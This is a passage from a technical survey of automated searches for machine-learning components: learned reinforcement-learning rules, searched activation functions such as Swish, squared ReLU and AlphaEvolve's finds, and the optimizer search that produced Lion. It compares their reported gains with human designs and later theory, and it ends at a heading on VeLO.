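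*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, on cooperative tasks. In a navigation task, MAPPO led after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 led after a million. In a cooking game, MAPPO did better with the partner it had trained with, but with unfamiliar partners Disco103 scored 10.0 and MAPPO scored 3.0.

There is little sign of adoption outside research so far. In *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, one programmer describes converting Disco103 to PyTorch, the most widely used software for training networks, to try it on language models.

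### Searching for readable rules again

Other groups have returned to searching for readable code, with language models proposing the changes. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) scores each rule by the best result it reaches at any point in training, which may favour unstable rules that briefly do well by luck. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) use repeated training runs to choose among finalists, which is necessary because scores can depend heavily on the random seed. On one robot-arm task, the same evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 with three different seeds.

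Li and colleagues evolved improvements to three standard rules and report gains on all 26 combinations of rule and task. For SAC, a rule for continuous control, the median gain was 39.8% over their own implementation. They then repeated the search on nine of the 17 SAC tasks from a stronger starting point, well-regarded open-source code. The median gain was 2.6%, compared with 20.1% over their own implementation on the same nine tasks.

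On a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, for example, evolution raised the score of the researchers' own version of SAC from 5,094 to 9,054. The open-source version scored 11,002 before any search and only 11,065 after it. Nearly all the winning SAC programs also replaced the squared error in the reward estimate with a loss less sensitive to outliers, an idea that ordinary DQN implementations already use.

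## Searched activation functions and which were adopted, 2017 to 2026

An activation function is a short formula, much smaller than a learning algorithm, and an engineer can usually swap one for another by changing a line of code. Swish and squared ReLU became well known through automated searches and are now in widely used networks, though people had worked on both before the searches found them.

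### Five functions

In the table, $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below $x$, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Function | Formula | $x=-1$ | $x=1$ | $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,x)$ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| Swish, or SiLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
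| Squared ReLU | $\max(0,x)^2$ | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| SwiGLU, with both inputs equal to $x$ | $x\,\sigma(x)\cdot x$ | 0.27 | 0.73 | 8.57 |

ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. GELU and Swish are smooth and dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near $x=-1.28$ and approaches zero as $x$ becomes more negative. Squared ReLU grows with the square of its input when the input is positive. SwiGLU takes two inputs, applies Swish to one and multiplies the result by the other.

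### The 2017 search

In 2017 ReLU was the default, because the gains from its many rivals varied from one network to the next. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built candidates from a unit of the form

$$b(u_1(x_1),\,u_2(x_2))$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ each come from a list of 25 functions of one number, such as $x^2$, $\sin x$ or $\sigma(x)$, and $b$ is one of ten ways to combine two numbers. A single unit allows at most 6,250 combinations, few enough to try them all. Chains of several units allow about $10^{12}$, and the researchers searched those with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as in the first architecture searches. They tested each candidate by substituting it for ReLU in a small image network and training the network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps.

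Complicated functions consistently did worse than simple ones, and the best had one or two units. Several of the best contained a sine or cosine, such as $\cos(x)-x$. The researchers tried eight of the top finds in three larger networks. Only two matched or beat ReLU in all three: $\max(x,\sigma(x))$ and $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, the second of which they named Swish. The number $\beta$ can be fixed or learned. At $\beta=0$ Swish is the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ReLU. Swish was easy to reach in this search space because one of the ten ways of combining two numbers was $\sigma(x_1)\cdot x_2$.

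On ImageNet, Ramachandran and colleagues compared Swish with ReLU and six other hand-made functions, trying at least three learning rates for each:

| Network | ReLU | Swish (learned $\beta$) | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6% | 74.9% | 74.7% (PReLU) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% (Softplus) |
| MobileNet | 72.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% (PReLU) |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4% | 78.7% | 78.7% (Softplus) |
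| Inception-v4 | 79.2% | 79.3% | 79.6% (Softplus) |

The first two rows give medians where there were three runs. Swish beat ReLU by 0.1 to 2.2 points, or 0.9 on average. Compared with the best of the other six, it ranged from 0.3 points worse to 0.2 points better. PReLU is a ReLU that lets through a learned fraction of each negative input, and Softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, is a smoothed ReLU.

This comparison is a little unfair to Swish, since nobody knows in advance which of the six will do best on a given network. Softplus averaged 0.7 points over ReLU on these five networks, but it did badly in a Transformer translating English to German. It scored 23.6 BLEU on the 2014 test set, while ReLU scored 27.8 and Swish 27.6. Swish's advantage was therefore mostly reliability across networks. All of these networks had been designed for ReLU, and Swish might have gained more in networks designed around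 it, as Ramachandran and colleagues expected.

### Earlier proposals by hand

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, had already arrived at a very similar curve by reasoning about dropout. If a network keeps each input $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$ and otherwise replaces it with zero, small inputs vanish more often than large ones, and the average result is $x\,\Phi(x)$, which is GELU. In one CIFAR-100 network, the error was 20.74% with GELU and 21.77% with ReLU. Swish with $\beta=1.702$, or $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$, closely approximates GELU.

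Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried $x\,\sigma(x)$, which they called the Sigmoid Linear Unit, or SiLU. It did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU.

In February 2017, eight months before the search paper, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed the same function, under the name SiLU, for game-playing agents in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. They took it from their earlier work on a different kind of network, whose energy formula contains the term $x\,\sigma(x)$. On a simplified version of Tetris, networks with one hidden layer averaged 214 points with SiLU and 191 with ReLU. In deeper networks, the difference was not significant (217 and 215).

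Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged that Swish with $\beta=1$ is the function Elfwing and colleagues had proposed. Their search added the adjustable $\beta$, which made little difference. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the five ImageNet networks. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits the function to Elfwing and colleagues and the name to Ramachandran and colleagues, yet also calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search. It would be more accurate to say that the search rediscovered it. Ramachandran and colleagues tested the function broadly and drew considerable attention to it, and EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 soon used it or a version that needs less compute.

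### SwiGLU, a combination made by hand

Language models took up Swish mainly as part of SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put together by hand. Its other half is the gated linear unit (GLU), which Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016 for convolutional language models. A GLU computes two linear transformations of the same input, passes one through a sigmoid and multiplies the two. Shazeer replaced the sigmoid with other functions and used the result in the feed-forward part of the Transformer:

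$$\text{FFN}(x)=\big(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

Here $x$ is a token's representation, $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry. The ordinary feed-forward part has only two matrices. To keep the number of weights and the computation the same, Shazeer cut the width of the gated versions by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text, with these losses at the end of training:

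| Function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 1.648 |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

Without a gate, Swish was slightly worse than ReLU. Going from plain ReLU to SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.041, and adding a gate with no activation function lowered it by 0.029. Using Swish instead of ReLU inside the gate lowered it by 0.009, about a fifth of the total. This difference is uncertain, because repeated shorter runs of the SwiGLU model had a standard deviation of 0.010. GELU, which was not found by search, did at least as well as Swish inside the gate. So search contributed little or nothing to SwiGLU's gain.

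The 2017 search could not have found gating, because each of its candidates took one number and returned one number, while a gate multiplies two numbers that the network computes with separate weights. Ramachandran and colleagues mentioned gating as an existing kind of activation function but limited their search to functions of one number, which can replace ReLU without any change to the architecture.

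Narang and colleagues also found that SwiGLU and GeGLU (the version with GELU) improved pretraining, fine-tuning and translation without slowing the model down. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success, attributing it to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theory as poorly understood.

### What current language models use

The original Transformer used ReLU. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, which then became standard, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). Meta's Llama models adopted SwiGLU, and by 2024 it was the most popular activation in language models. *PowLU* (2026) still calls it prevalent, citing the Llama 3 and Qwen3 reports.

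Among recent open models, the dense versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses GeGLU, as did Google's older T5 v1.1. These examples come from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), which describes a way to reconstruct the weights of layers that use these functions.

NVIDIA chose squared ReLU instead. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists it for the model's expert layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-weight model with the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Super, and NVIDIA's researchers give squared ReLU as the activation function of the Nemotron 3 design. The models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October, start from Nemotron 3 weights, so they very probably use it too.

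### Squared ReLU after Primer

Squared ReLU, the most effective change in Primer, is more clearly a product of search. Others had studied powers of ReLU before, but David So and colleagues knew of no earlier use in Transformers.

Squared ReLU is a gate whose two inputs are the same. ReGLU, the gated version of ReLU, computes $\max(0,xW)\otimes xV$. If $V$ equals $W$, this is exactly $\max(0,xW)^2$, which uses one fewer weight matrix. So and colleagues found that squared ReLU gave better language models than ReGLU or SwiGLU, and suggested that it captured the benefit of gating in a simpler form.

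Later comparisons do not bear out that lead. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, trained models of the same size with the same recipe and found squared ReLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU comparable in performance. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU at six sizes, with equal numbers of weights and equal computation:

| Total weights | Training tokens | Training loss, squared ReLU | Training loss, SwiGLU | SwiGLU's advantage |
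|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.995 | 1.986 | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.757 | 1.749 | 0.5% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.577 | 1.563 | 0.9% |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.468 | 1.454 | 1.0% |

SwiGLU also did better at the two sizes omitted here, and on validation data at all six sizes. In this family of models, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.054, so lowering loss by 1% takes about $0.99^{-1/0.054}\approx1.20$ times the compute. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg put its net advantage at 15 to 20%. They tested this only in nGPT, a Transformer variant that keeps its weight vectors and token representations at length one, and results might differ in the ordinary Nemotron design. Still, this is the largest of these comparisons, and SwiGLU's lead over the searched function grows with scale.

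Squared ReLU also lets a program skip some arithmetic, an advantage that Primer's search did not score. It outputs exactly zero for every negative input, and during training most of its outputs become zero, so the arithmetic for those can be skipped. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, performance fell by less than 0.1% when nearly 90% of the units were inactive, the best trade-off of any function they tried. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) uses a GPU feature that speeds up multiplication when two of every four numbers are zero, and reports faster training and inference with no loss of accuracy. *Q-Sparse* (2024) puts squared ReLU inside a gate to get more zeros there too.

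Plain ReLU also produces zeros. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports that several pretrained language models kept about the same accuracy after fine-tuning with ReLU, GELU or SiLU, while the ReLU versions needed much less computation to run. This makes it hard to credit the search with all the savings from sparsity.

Squared ReLU is also part of the recipe in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Given its use there and in the Nemotron models, it is probably the most widely used component that a search introduced to Transformers. Its benefit is less well established than its adoption, since results on training efficiency range from slightly better than SwiGLU to clearly worse.

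### Later searches and AlphaEvolve

*Three Decades of Activations* (2024) surveys 400 activation functions, but the language models named above use only a handful. Later searches have added to the list without changing that.

*Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2020) reports that exhaustive search and evolution both found functions that beat ReLU and Swish on small image tasks. Functions evolved for one network and dataset also worked on another, but $\sigma(x)\cdot\text{erf}(x)$, which was evolved for the second, worked better (erf is an S-shaped curve related to $\Phi$). The main benefit came from specializing the function to the network and dataset, which requires a new search each time.

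In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) searched for activation functions with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic score selects among them. The search started from ReLU and allowed any Python function within a limit on computation. The system scored each candidate by training small networks with it to imitate polynomials, waves and physics formulas on one range of inputs, such as 0 to 0.5, and measuring their error on another, such as 0.5 to 1. The researchers hoped that functions that extrapolate well on these toy problems would also help larger networks on unfamiliar data.

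In a typical run, AlphaEvolve first rediscovered functions such as Swish and GELU, then modified them, and finally wrote elaborate functions that used statistics of the whole batch. The researchers then trained standard networks from scratch with the finds. CLRS-30 tests whether a network that has learned to imitate algorithms can handle larger inputs than it trained on, and the molecule task tests predictions on new chemical structures. The first column is an error, so lower is better, and the others are scores:

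| Function | Toy problems (error × 1,000) | CLRS-30 | Molecules | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 0.862 | 0.756 | 0.947 | 0.735 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 0.874 | 0.758 | 0.948 | 0.745 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 0.867 | 0.765 | 0.946 | 0.745 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 0.833 | 0.755 | 0.886 | 0.610 |

GELU-Sinc, which the researchers considered the best find overall, multiplies GELU by a ripple that fades away from zero:

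$$\text{GELU}(x)\left(1+\frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right)$$

It gained 1.3 points over GELU on CLRS-30 and 1.8 on molecules, and lost 0.6 on ImageNet. The researchers chose it after comparing ten functions on these same tasks, so part of its lead may be luck. GELUSine adds $0.1\sin x$ to GELU and was about level with it. Turbulent had by far the lowest error on the toy problems used as a proxy, but it transferred poorly, scoring 12.5 points below ReLU on ImageNet. It uses the mean and spread of the batch, and seems to have fitted peculiarities of the toy data.

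None of these four tests involves language modelling, where a small gain would matter most. The 2017 search had also found functions with sines and cosines, which Ramachandran and colleagues recommended exploring, so the ripples are not entirely new.

Hand-designed functions have not improved much on SwiGLU either. *PowLU* replaces it with a function meant to prevent the very large values that SwiGLU can produce, and reports competitive results. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests another hand-designed gate, whose training curves are almost indistinguishable from SwiGLU's in models with 9 and 30 million weights. In *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025), Swish was slightly ahead of GELU inside a modified gate, and ReLU was a little behind both. Many activation functions give nearly the same loss inside a gate, so a search that changes only the activation function probably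 has little left to gain in language models.

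## The search for optimizers, from PowerSign to Lion, 2017 to 2023

Like an activation function, an optimizer is a short formula that engineers can swap into existing code, but it usually also keeps running averages of the gradient from one training step to the next. Google's 2017 search for optimizers kept the calculation of those averages fixed, while its 2023 search could change it and found Lion.

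### PowerSign and AddSign

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, built update rules from the same kind of unit as that year's activation-function search, but with different inputs, including the gradient $g$, its square and cube, running averages of all three, random noise and the complete Adam update. The output of one unit can feed into the next, forming expression trees up to four levels deep. To keep the search manageable, they used only some of the inputs at a time, which left between $10^6$ and $10^{11}$ possible rules.

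A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed the rules. The program tried each one at seven learning rates on a two-layer convolutional network, trained the network for five passes through CIFAR-10 at the best rate, and used the resulting accuracy as the reward. A search typically took less than a day on 100 ordinary processors.

Many of the best rules contained the product $\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)$, where $m$ is the running average of the gradient. The product is 1 when the new gradient has the same sign as the average, and −1 when it has the opposite sign. Two families of rules use it to set $\Delta w$, the amount that the optimizer subtracts from the weight:

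$$\text{PowerSign:}\;\; \Delta w=\eta\, e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\,g \qquad\quad \text{AddSign:}\;\; \Delta w=\eta\,(1+\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m))\,g$$

PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72 when the signs agree and by 0.37 when they differ. AddSign doubles the gradient or ignores it.

The results were mixed. A NASNet small enough for phones reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with PowerSign and 73.5% with RMSProp, an older relative of Adam. In Google's translation system, PowerSign scored 25.0 BLEU against Adam's 24.5. But tuned stochastic gradient descent was about level with both discovered optimizers on CIFAR-10, and Adam beat them on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 63.3 against 64.8 for PowerSign.

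The fixed inputs limited what this search could find. A rule could use $m$, but only with a decay rate of 0.9, and it could not change how $m$ accumulated or store a different quantity for the next step. The search therefore could not have found Lion, which depends on such a change.

### Searching over optimizer programs

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched over short programs instead of expression trees. Each program receives a weight array, its gradient, the current value of the learning-rate schedule and two stored variables, and returns an update and new values for the two variables. These variables can hold anything the program computes, including new kinds of running averages, but the program never needs more memory than AdamW.

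A program is a list of statements, each of which applies one of 45 mathematical functions to existing variables or constants. With $n_f$ functions, $n_v$ variables and $n_a$ arguments per statement, the number of programs with $l$ statements is roughly

$$n_f^{\,l}\; n_v^{\,n_a l}$$

The search started from a simplified AdamW program with nine statements and nine variables. If each statement takes two arguments, there are about $10^{32}$ programs of that size, not counting the choice of constants.

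The search used AutoML-Zero's evolutionary loop and similar mutations, with tournaments of two and a population of 1,000 programs that began as copies of AdamW. Mutations could also change constants, so evolution tuned settings such as the learning rate. Chen and colleagues let programs keep statements that did nothing, because a useful change may need several mutations and the first ones may have no effect alone. By the end of a run, about 70% of statements did nothing.

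Most new programs were invalid or duplicates, so the search traced each one symbolically before training with it. If the types or shapes of a program's variables were incompatible, the search mutated the parent again until it got a valid child. It also computed a fingerprint of how each program's outputs depended on its inputs, and reused the earlier score if the fingerprint matched a previous one. About 89% of programs matched an earlier one, so a run that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs had to train with only 20,000 to 30,000.

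The proxy tasks were a two-layer Transformer trained on text and a three-layer vision Transformer, or ViT, which treats patches of an image like tokens. Each evaluation took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The full search used about 3,000 TPU v2 days, including five parallel runs and a second round that restarted from the best program found.

### Evolution against random search and tuning

Chen and colleagues also scored more than two million random programs on a proxy task that took little compute. The best of them was clearly worse than AdamW, which puts a rough limit on how common good optimizers are in this space. In the image-cell spaces, by contrast, a few dozen random draws often included a good network.

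Two further controls each had four times as much compute as an evolutionary run. One was random search, and the other was automated hyperparameter tuning, in which evolution started from AdamW and could change only the constants. Evolution over whole programs clearly beat both on average over five runs. The tuning control is more informative, because without it, all the gain over AdamW could have come from a better learning rate. However, it covers only the small proxy tasks, and the target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger.

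### Meta-overfitting

Programs that did better on the proxy tasks did not always do better on larger ones. Chen and colleagues tracked how the best programs from each run performed on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point, the score on the larger task began to get worse while the proxy score kept improving, because evolution had begun to favor programs that fit peculiarities of the small task. They called this meta-overfitting. It began 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another.

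Of 50 runs, about half overfitted early, while a long tail overfitted much later and tended to produce programs that worked better on larger tasks. Running many searches therefore helped where extending a single search could not, because more time only worsens the result of a run that has already overfitted.

The researchers also tested the programs they found on progressively larger tasks, a process they called funnel selection. If a program beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the proxy, they tested it on a task 100 times the proxy's size. They dropped the rest. Most of the compute for large tests thus went to programs that had already shown some transfer.

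The search tended to find programs with stronger regularization when the proxy task had less training data. Shorter searches tended to produce simple variants of AdamW, including one that matched AdaGrad, an optimizer from 2011, and one that resembled AdaBelief, a more recent human design.

### From the raw program to Lion

The raw program behind Lion has 21 statements, eight of which have no effect on its output. An automatic check removed those. Apart from two operations that first alter the gradient, the remaining program does the following, where $v$ is a stored variable and $v'$ its new value:

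$$m = 0.1\,g+0.9\,v \qquad v' = -0.109\,g+1.109\,m \qquad \text{update}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}+0.46\,w$$

It then multiplies the update by the learning rate.

The square root of $m^2$ is $|m|$, and $m/|m|$ is 1 when $m$ is positive and −1 when $m$ is negative. Three of the program's statements (squaring, taking the root and dividing) can therefore be replaced with $\text{sign}(m)$. The program is close to its starting point, AdamW, which divides $m$ by the root of an average of squared gradients instead of the root of $m^2$.

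The first two formulas are both interpolations, which mix two quantities with weights that add up to 1. Call their constants $a=0.9$ and $b=1.109$. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$v'=(1-b)\,g+b\,\big[(1-a)\,g+a\,v\big]=(1-ab)\,g+ab\,v$$

This is an ordinary running average of the gradient with a decay rate of $ab$. Only the product matters, so one constant can be above 1. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which changed the product from 0.998 to 0.99. A running average covers roughly the last $1/(1-ab)$ steps, so the rounding shortened it from about 560 steps in the evolved program to 100 in the published one. For language models, the researchers shortened it further, to about 50.

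They removed three more operations by hand. One stored a hyperbolic cosine in $m$, which the next step overwrote before using it. The other two limited the overall length of the gradient and took its arcsine, and removing them caused no loss of quality. With $m$ now standing for the stored average, the result is Lion:

$$c_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$
$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,\text{sign}(c_t)$$
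$$m_t=\beta_2 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

Lion combines the new gradient with its stored average twice, using $\beta_1=0.9$ and then $\beta_2=0.99$ by default. The first result sets the step's direction and gives the current gradient about 11 times the weight of the previous one. The second becomes the new stored average, which changes slowly.

People therefore did much of the work. They chose the functions and the proxy tasks, picked this program from several good ones (partly because it was simple and used little memory), and simplified it. They also rounded its constants and retuned the learning rate and weight decay for each real task.

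### One step of AdamW and Lion

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its running average of gradients is 0.010, and a new gradient of −0.060 arrives. For AdamW, suppose also that the average squared gradient is 0.0004 and that training has run long enough that the bias corrections for early steps no longer matter. Lion has a tenth of AdamW's learning rate and ten times its weight decay, as was typical in the experiments.

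| Calculation | AdamW ($\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=0.1$) | Lion ($\eta=0.0001$, $\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of old average and new gradient | 0.9 × 0.010 − 0.1 × 0.060 = 0.003 | 0.9 × 0.010 − 0.1 × 0.060 = 0.003 |
| Rescaling | 0.003 / √0.000403 = 0.149 | sign(0.003) = 1 |
| Step | 0.000149 | 0.000100 |
| Weight decay | 0.000050 | 0.000050 |
| New weight | 0.499801 | 0.499850 |
| Stored average of gradients | 0.003 | 0.99 × 0.010 − 0.01 × 0.060 = 0.0093 |

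AdamW's step is only 15% of its learning rate, because the new gradient has the opposite sign to the old average and nearly cancels it. Lion still moves by its full learning rate. If the new gradient were −0.100, the mix would be −0.001, and Lion would take an equally large step in the opposite direction, while AdamW would move by only 0.00005. Because Lion's steps never shrink like this, it needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW, usually by a factor of 3 to 10. It then needs a larger $\lambda$ to keep $\eta\lambda$, the share of the weight that decays at each step, about the same.

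Lion stores one average per weight, while AdamW stores two. In one case this cut the number of TPU chips needed to train a ViT from 16 to 8. Lion's simpler arithmetic also made each step 2 to 15% faster.

### How new Lion was

Lion's closest predecessor is Signum, which *signSGD* (2018) introduced as a variant of its main method. Signum takes the sign of a running average of gradients. Lion adds AdamW's decoupled weight decay and a second interpolation, which mixes the current gradient into the average again. NAdam, another human design, had already mixed in the current gradient a second time.

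Chen and colleagues tested what the second interpolation contributes by training two ViTs on ImageNet with the single-average rule. They also retested the 2017 finds, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay of the established optimizers:

| Optimizer | Smaller ViT | Larger ViT |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| PowerSign | 77.36% | 78.95% |
| AddSign | 77.37% | 78.50% |
| Sign of one average, $\beta=0.9$ | 78.23% | 79.54% |
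| Sign of one average, $\beta=0.99$ | 78.19% | 79.90% |
| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |

In these tests, the single-average rule did worse than AdamW. Lion's second interpolation improved results by about a point, enough to outperform AdamW. The 2017 search could not have found it because it could not separate the two decay rates. Lion recombines known parts, but this particular combination seems to have been new.

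A later, smaller search also produced sign-based updates. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) treats this as independent support for them, though its evolved rule keeps some of Adam's scaling. The search trained candidates for only 500 steps, so the result is weak evidence about long runs.

### The reported gains

Chen and colleagues tested Lion on many more tasks than earlier optimizer searches covered. For the largest models, they compared it with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that saves memory by storing the squared gradients in compressed form.

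| Task | Baseline | Reported result for Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT, no strong augmentation | AdamW | 77.4% against 75.5% |
| ImageNet, same ViT, strong augmentation | AdamW | 80.8% against 80.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AdamW | 76.5% against 76.3% |
| Image-text model, ImageNet without fine-tuning | Adafactor | 88.3% against 85.7% |
| Generating images of 256 × 256 pixels | AdamW | same quality in 2.3x fewer steps |
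| Language model, 731 million weights, trained on books | AdamW | 2x speedup |
| Language models, 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights | Adafactor | no difference in perplexity |
| Fine-tuning T5 for language understanding | AdamW | 0.4 to 0.5 points higher |

Augmentation here means randomly distorting the training images. The image-text model beat the previous best result by two points. Google also used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads.

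The largest claim for Lion is a saving of up to 5x in the compute for pretraining on JFT, a collection of 300 million images, but this compares models of different sizes. A ViT with 305 million weights scored 90.43% on a relabelled version of ImageNet after 7 passes through JFT with Lion, while a ViT with 633 million weights scored 90.27% after 14 passes with AdamW. The smaller model reached 90.11% after 14 passes with AdamW, so for that model Lion was more than twice as fast. All three scores are within about a third of a percentage point of each other, and accuracy rises so slowly at this level that a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute.

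The results for large language models are weaker. The three largest models were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and their perplexity was the same with Lion as with Adafactor throughout training. When given one example, the models trained with Lion scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on average across 21 language-understanding tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity the more reliable measure.

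One likely reason for this pattern is that Lion acts partly as a regularizer. On ImageNet without strong augmentation, the ViT trained with Lion had a higher training loss than the one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was two points more accurate on new images. Regularization should help less when augmentation already limits overfitting or when the dataset is so large that the model barely overfits, and Lion's advantage did shrink in both cases. Frontier language models train on very large datasets, so this part of the gain would be small for them.

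Batch size may also have favoured Lion. In one test on ImageNet, AdamW worked best with batches of 256 images and Lion with batches of 4,096, the size used in the main ViT comparisons. Comparing each optimizer at its best batch size would probably show a smaller gap, though large batches are useful in practice because they can be split across many chips.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They report little difference on ResNets or in the base model of a text-to-image system, and expect none with batches below 64. They also note that the search space favours optimizers similar to existing ones, and that people still have to simplify the discovered optimizers by hand. Independent comparisons with more fully tuned baselines came later.

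### A theory after the fact

Human-designed optimizers often come with a mathematical argument for why they should work. Lion had none, and *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) points out that its heuristic discovery gives no guarantee that training converges. Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, a different team from the one that found it, showed that Lion minimizes the loss while keeping every weight within fixed bounds:

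$$\min_w\; L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |w_i|\le \frac{1}{\lambda}\;\text{ for every weight}$$

The bound follows from the update rule in two lines. The sign term moves a weight by at most $\eta$, so

$$|w_{t+1}|\le(1-\eta\lambda)\,|w_t|+\eta$$

and subtracting $1/\lambda$ from both sides gives

$$|w_{t+1}|-\frac1\lambda\le(1-\eta\lambda)\left(|w_t|-\frac1\lambda\right)$$

When a weight exceeds the bound, the decay outweighs the sign term, and the excess shrinks by at least the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. With $\lambda=10$, which the Lion team used for one of its ViTs, every weight ends up between −0.1 and 0.1. In a small ResNet trained with the same $\lambda$, all the weights were inside the bound after about 200 steps.

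It is harder to prove that Lion goes on to reduce the loss inside the bounds, because momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while. Lizhang Chen and colleagues found a different quantity that never rises, known as a Lyapunov function:

$$H=L(w)+k\sum_i\big(|m_i|+\lambda\,w_i m_i\big)$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant. Inside the bounds, $\lambda w_i$ lies between −1 and 1, so no term in the sum can be negative and $H$ is never below the loss. In the limit of very small steps, $H$ keeps falling until training reaches a point where neither the weights nor the averages would change. With ordinary step sizes, the same holds up to a small error. This guarantees that training settles within the bounds, but not that it finds the best point there. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*, later proved a convergence rate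 of order $d^{1/2}T^{-1/4}$ for $d$ weights and $T$ steps, so halving the bound on the error takes 16 times as many steps.

The theorists were surprised that a program search had produced something so orderly. Qiang Liu recalls in *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer* that they did not believe Lion was right at first and tried hard to find more principled variants. Weight decay explains part of the order. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* shows that decoupled weight decay bounds the weights whenever the rest of the update has a limited size, and Lion inherited its weight decay from the AdamW program that started the search.

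The theory also covers optimizers that replace the sign with other functions. When Lizhang Chen and colleagues tried several, the sign worked best on a ViT and on GPT-2, but the order was reversed on ResNet-50. They note that this fits Lion's origin, since the search that found it used Transformers in its proxy tasks. The 2017 search scored its candidates on a convolutional network, so it might not have selected Lion even if Lion had been in its search space.

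*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon belongs to the same family. Lion reduces each number in the averaged gradient to 1 or −1. Muon does something similar to a whole matrix, by setting its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) to about 1. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix to $1/\lambda$. The Lion search could not have found Muon, because the functions available to it acted on numbers one at a time or treated arrays as long vectors, and none multiplied matrices.

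## Lion and VeLO against tuned AdamW and Muon, 2022 to 2026

The team that found Lion reported speedups of about 2x over AdamW on some tasks. A few months earlier, Google had published VeLO, an optimizer that is itself a trained neural network, and claimed even larger speedups. Other groups have since tested both against stronger baselines. Keller Jordan and colleagues designed another optimizer, Muon, by hand, and it has improved on AdamW more than Lion has.

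### An optimizer that is itself a network

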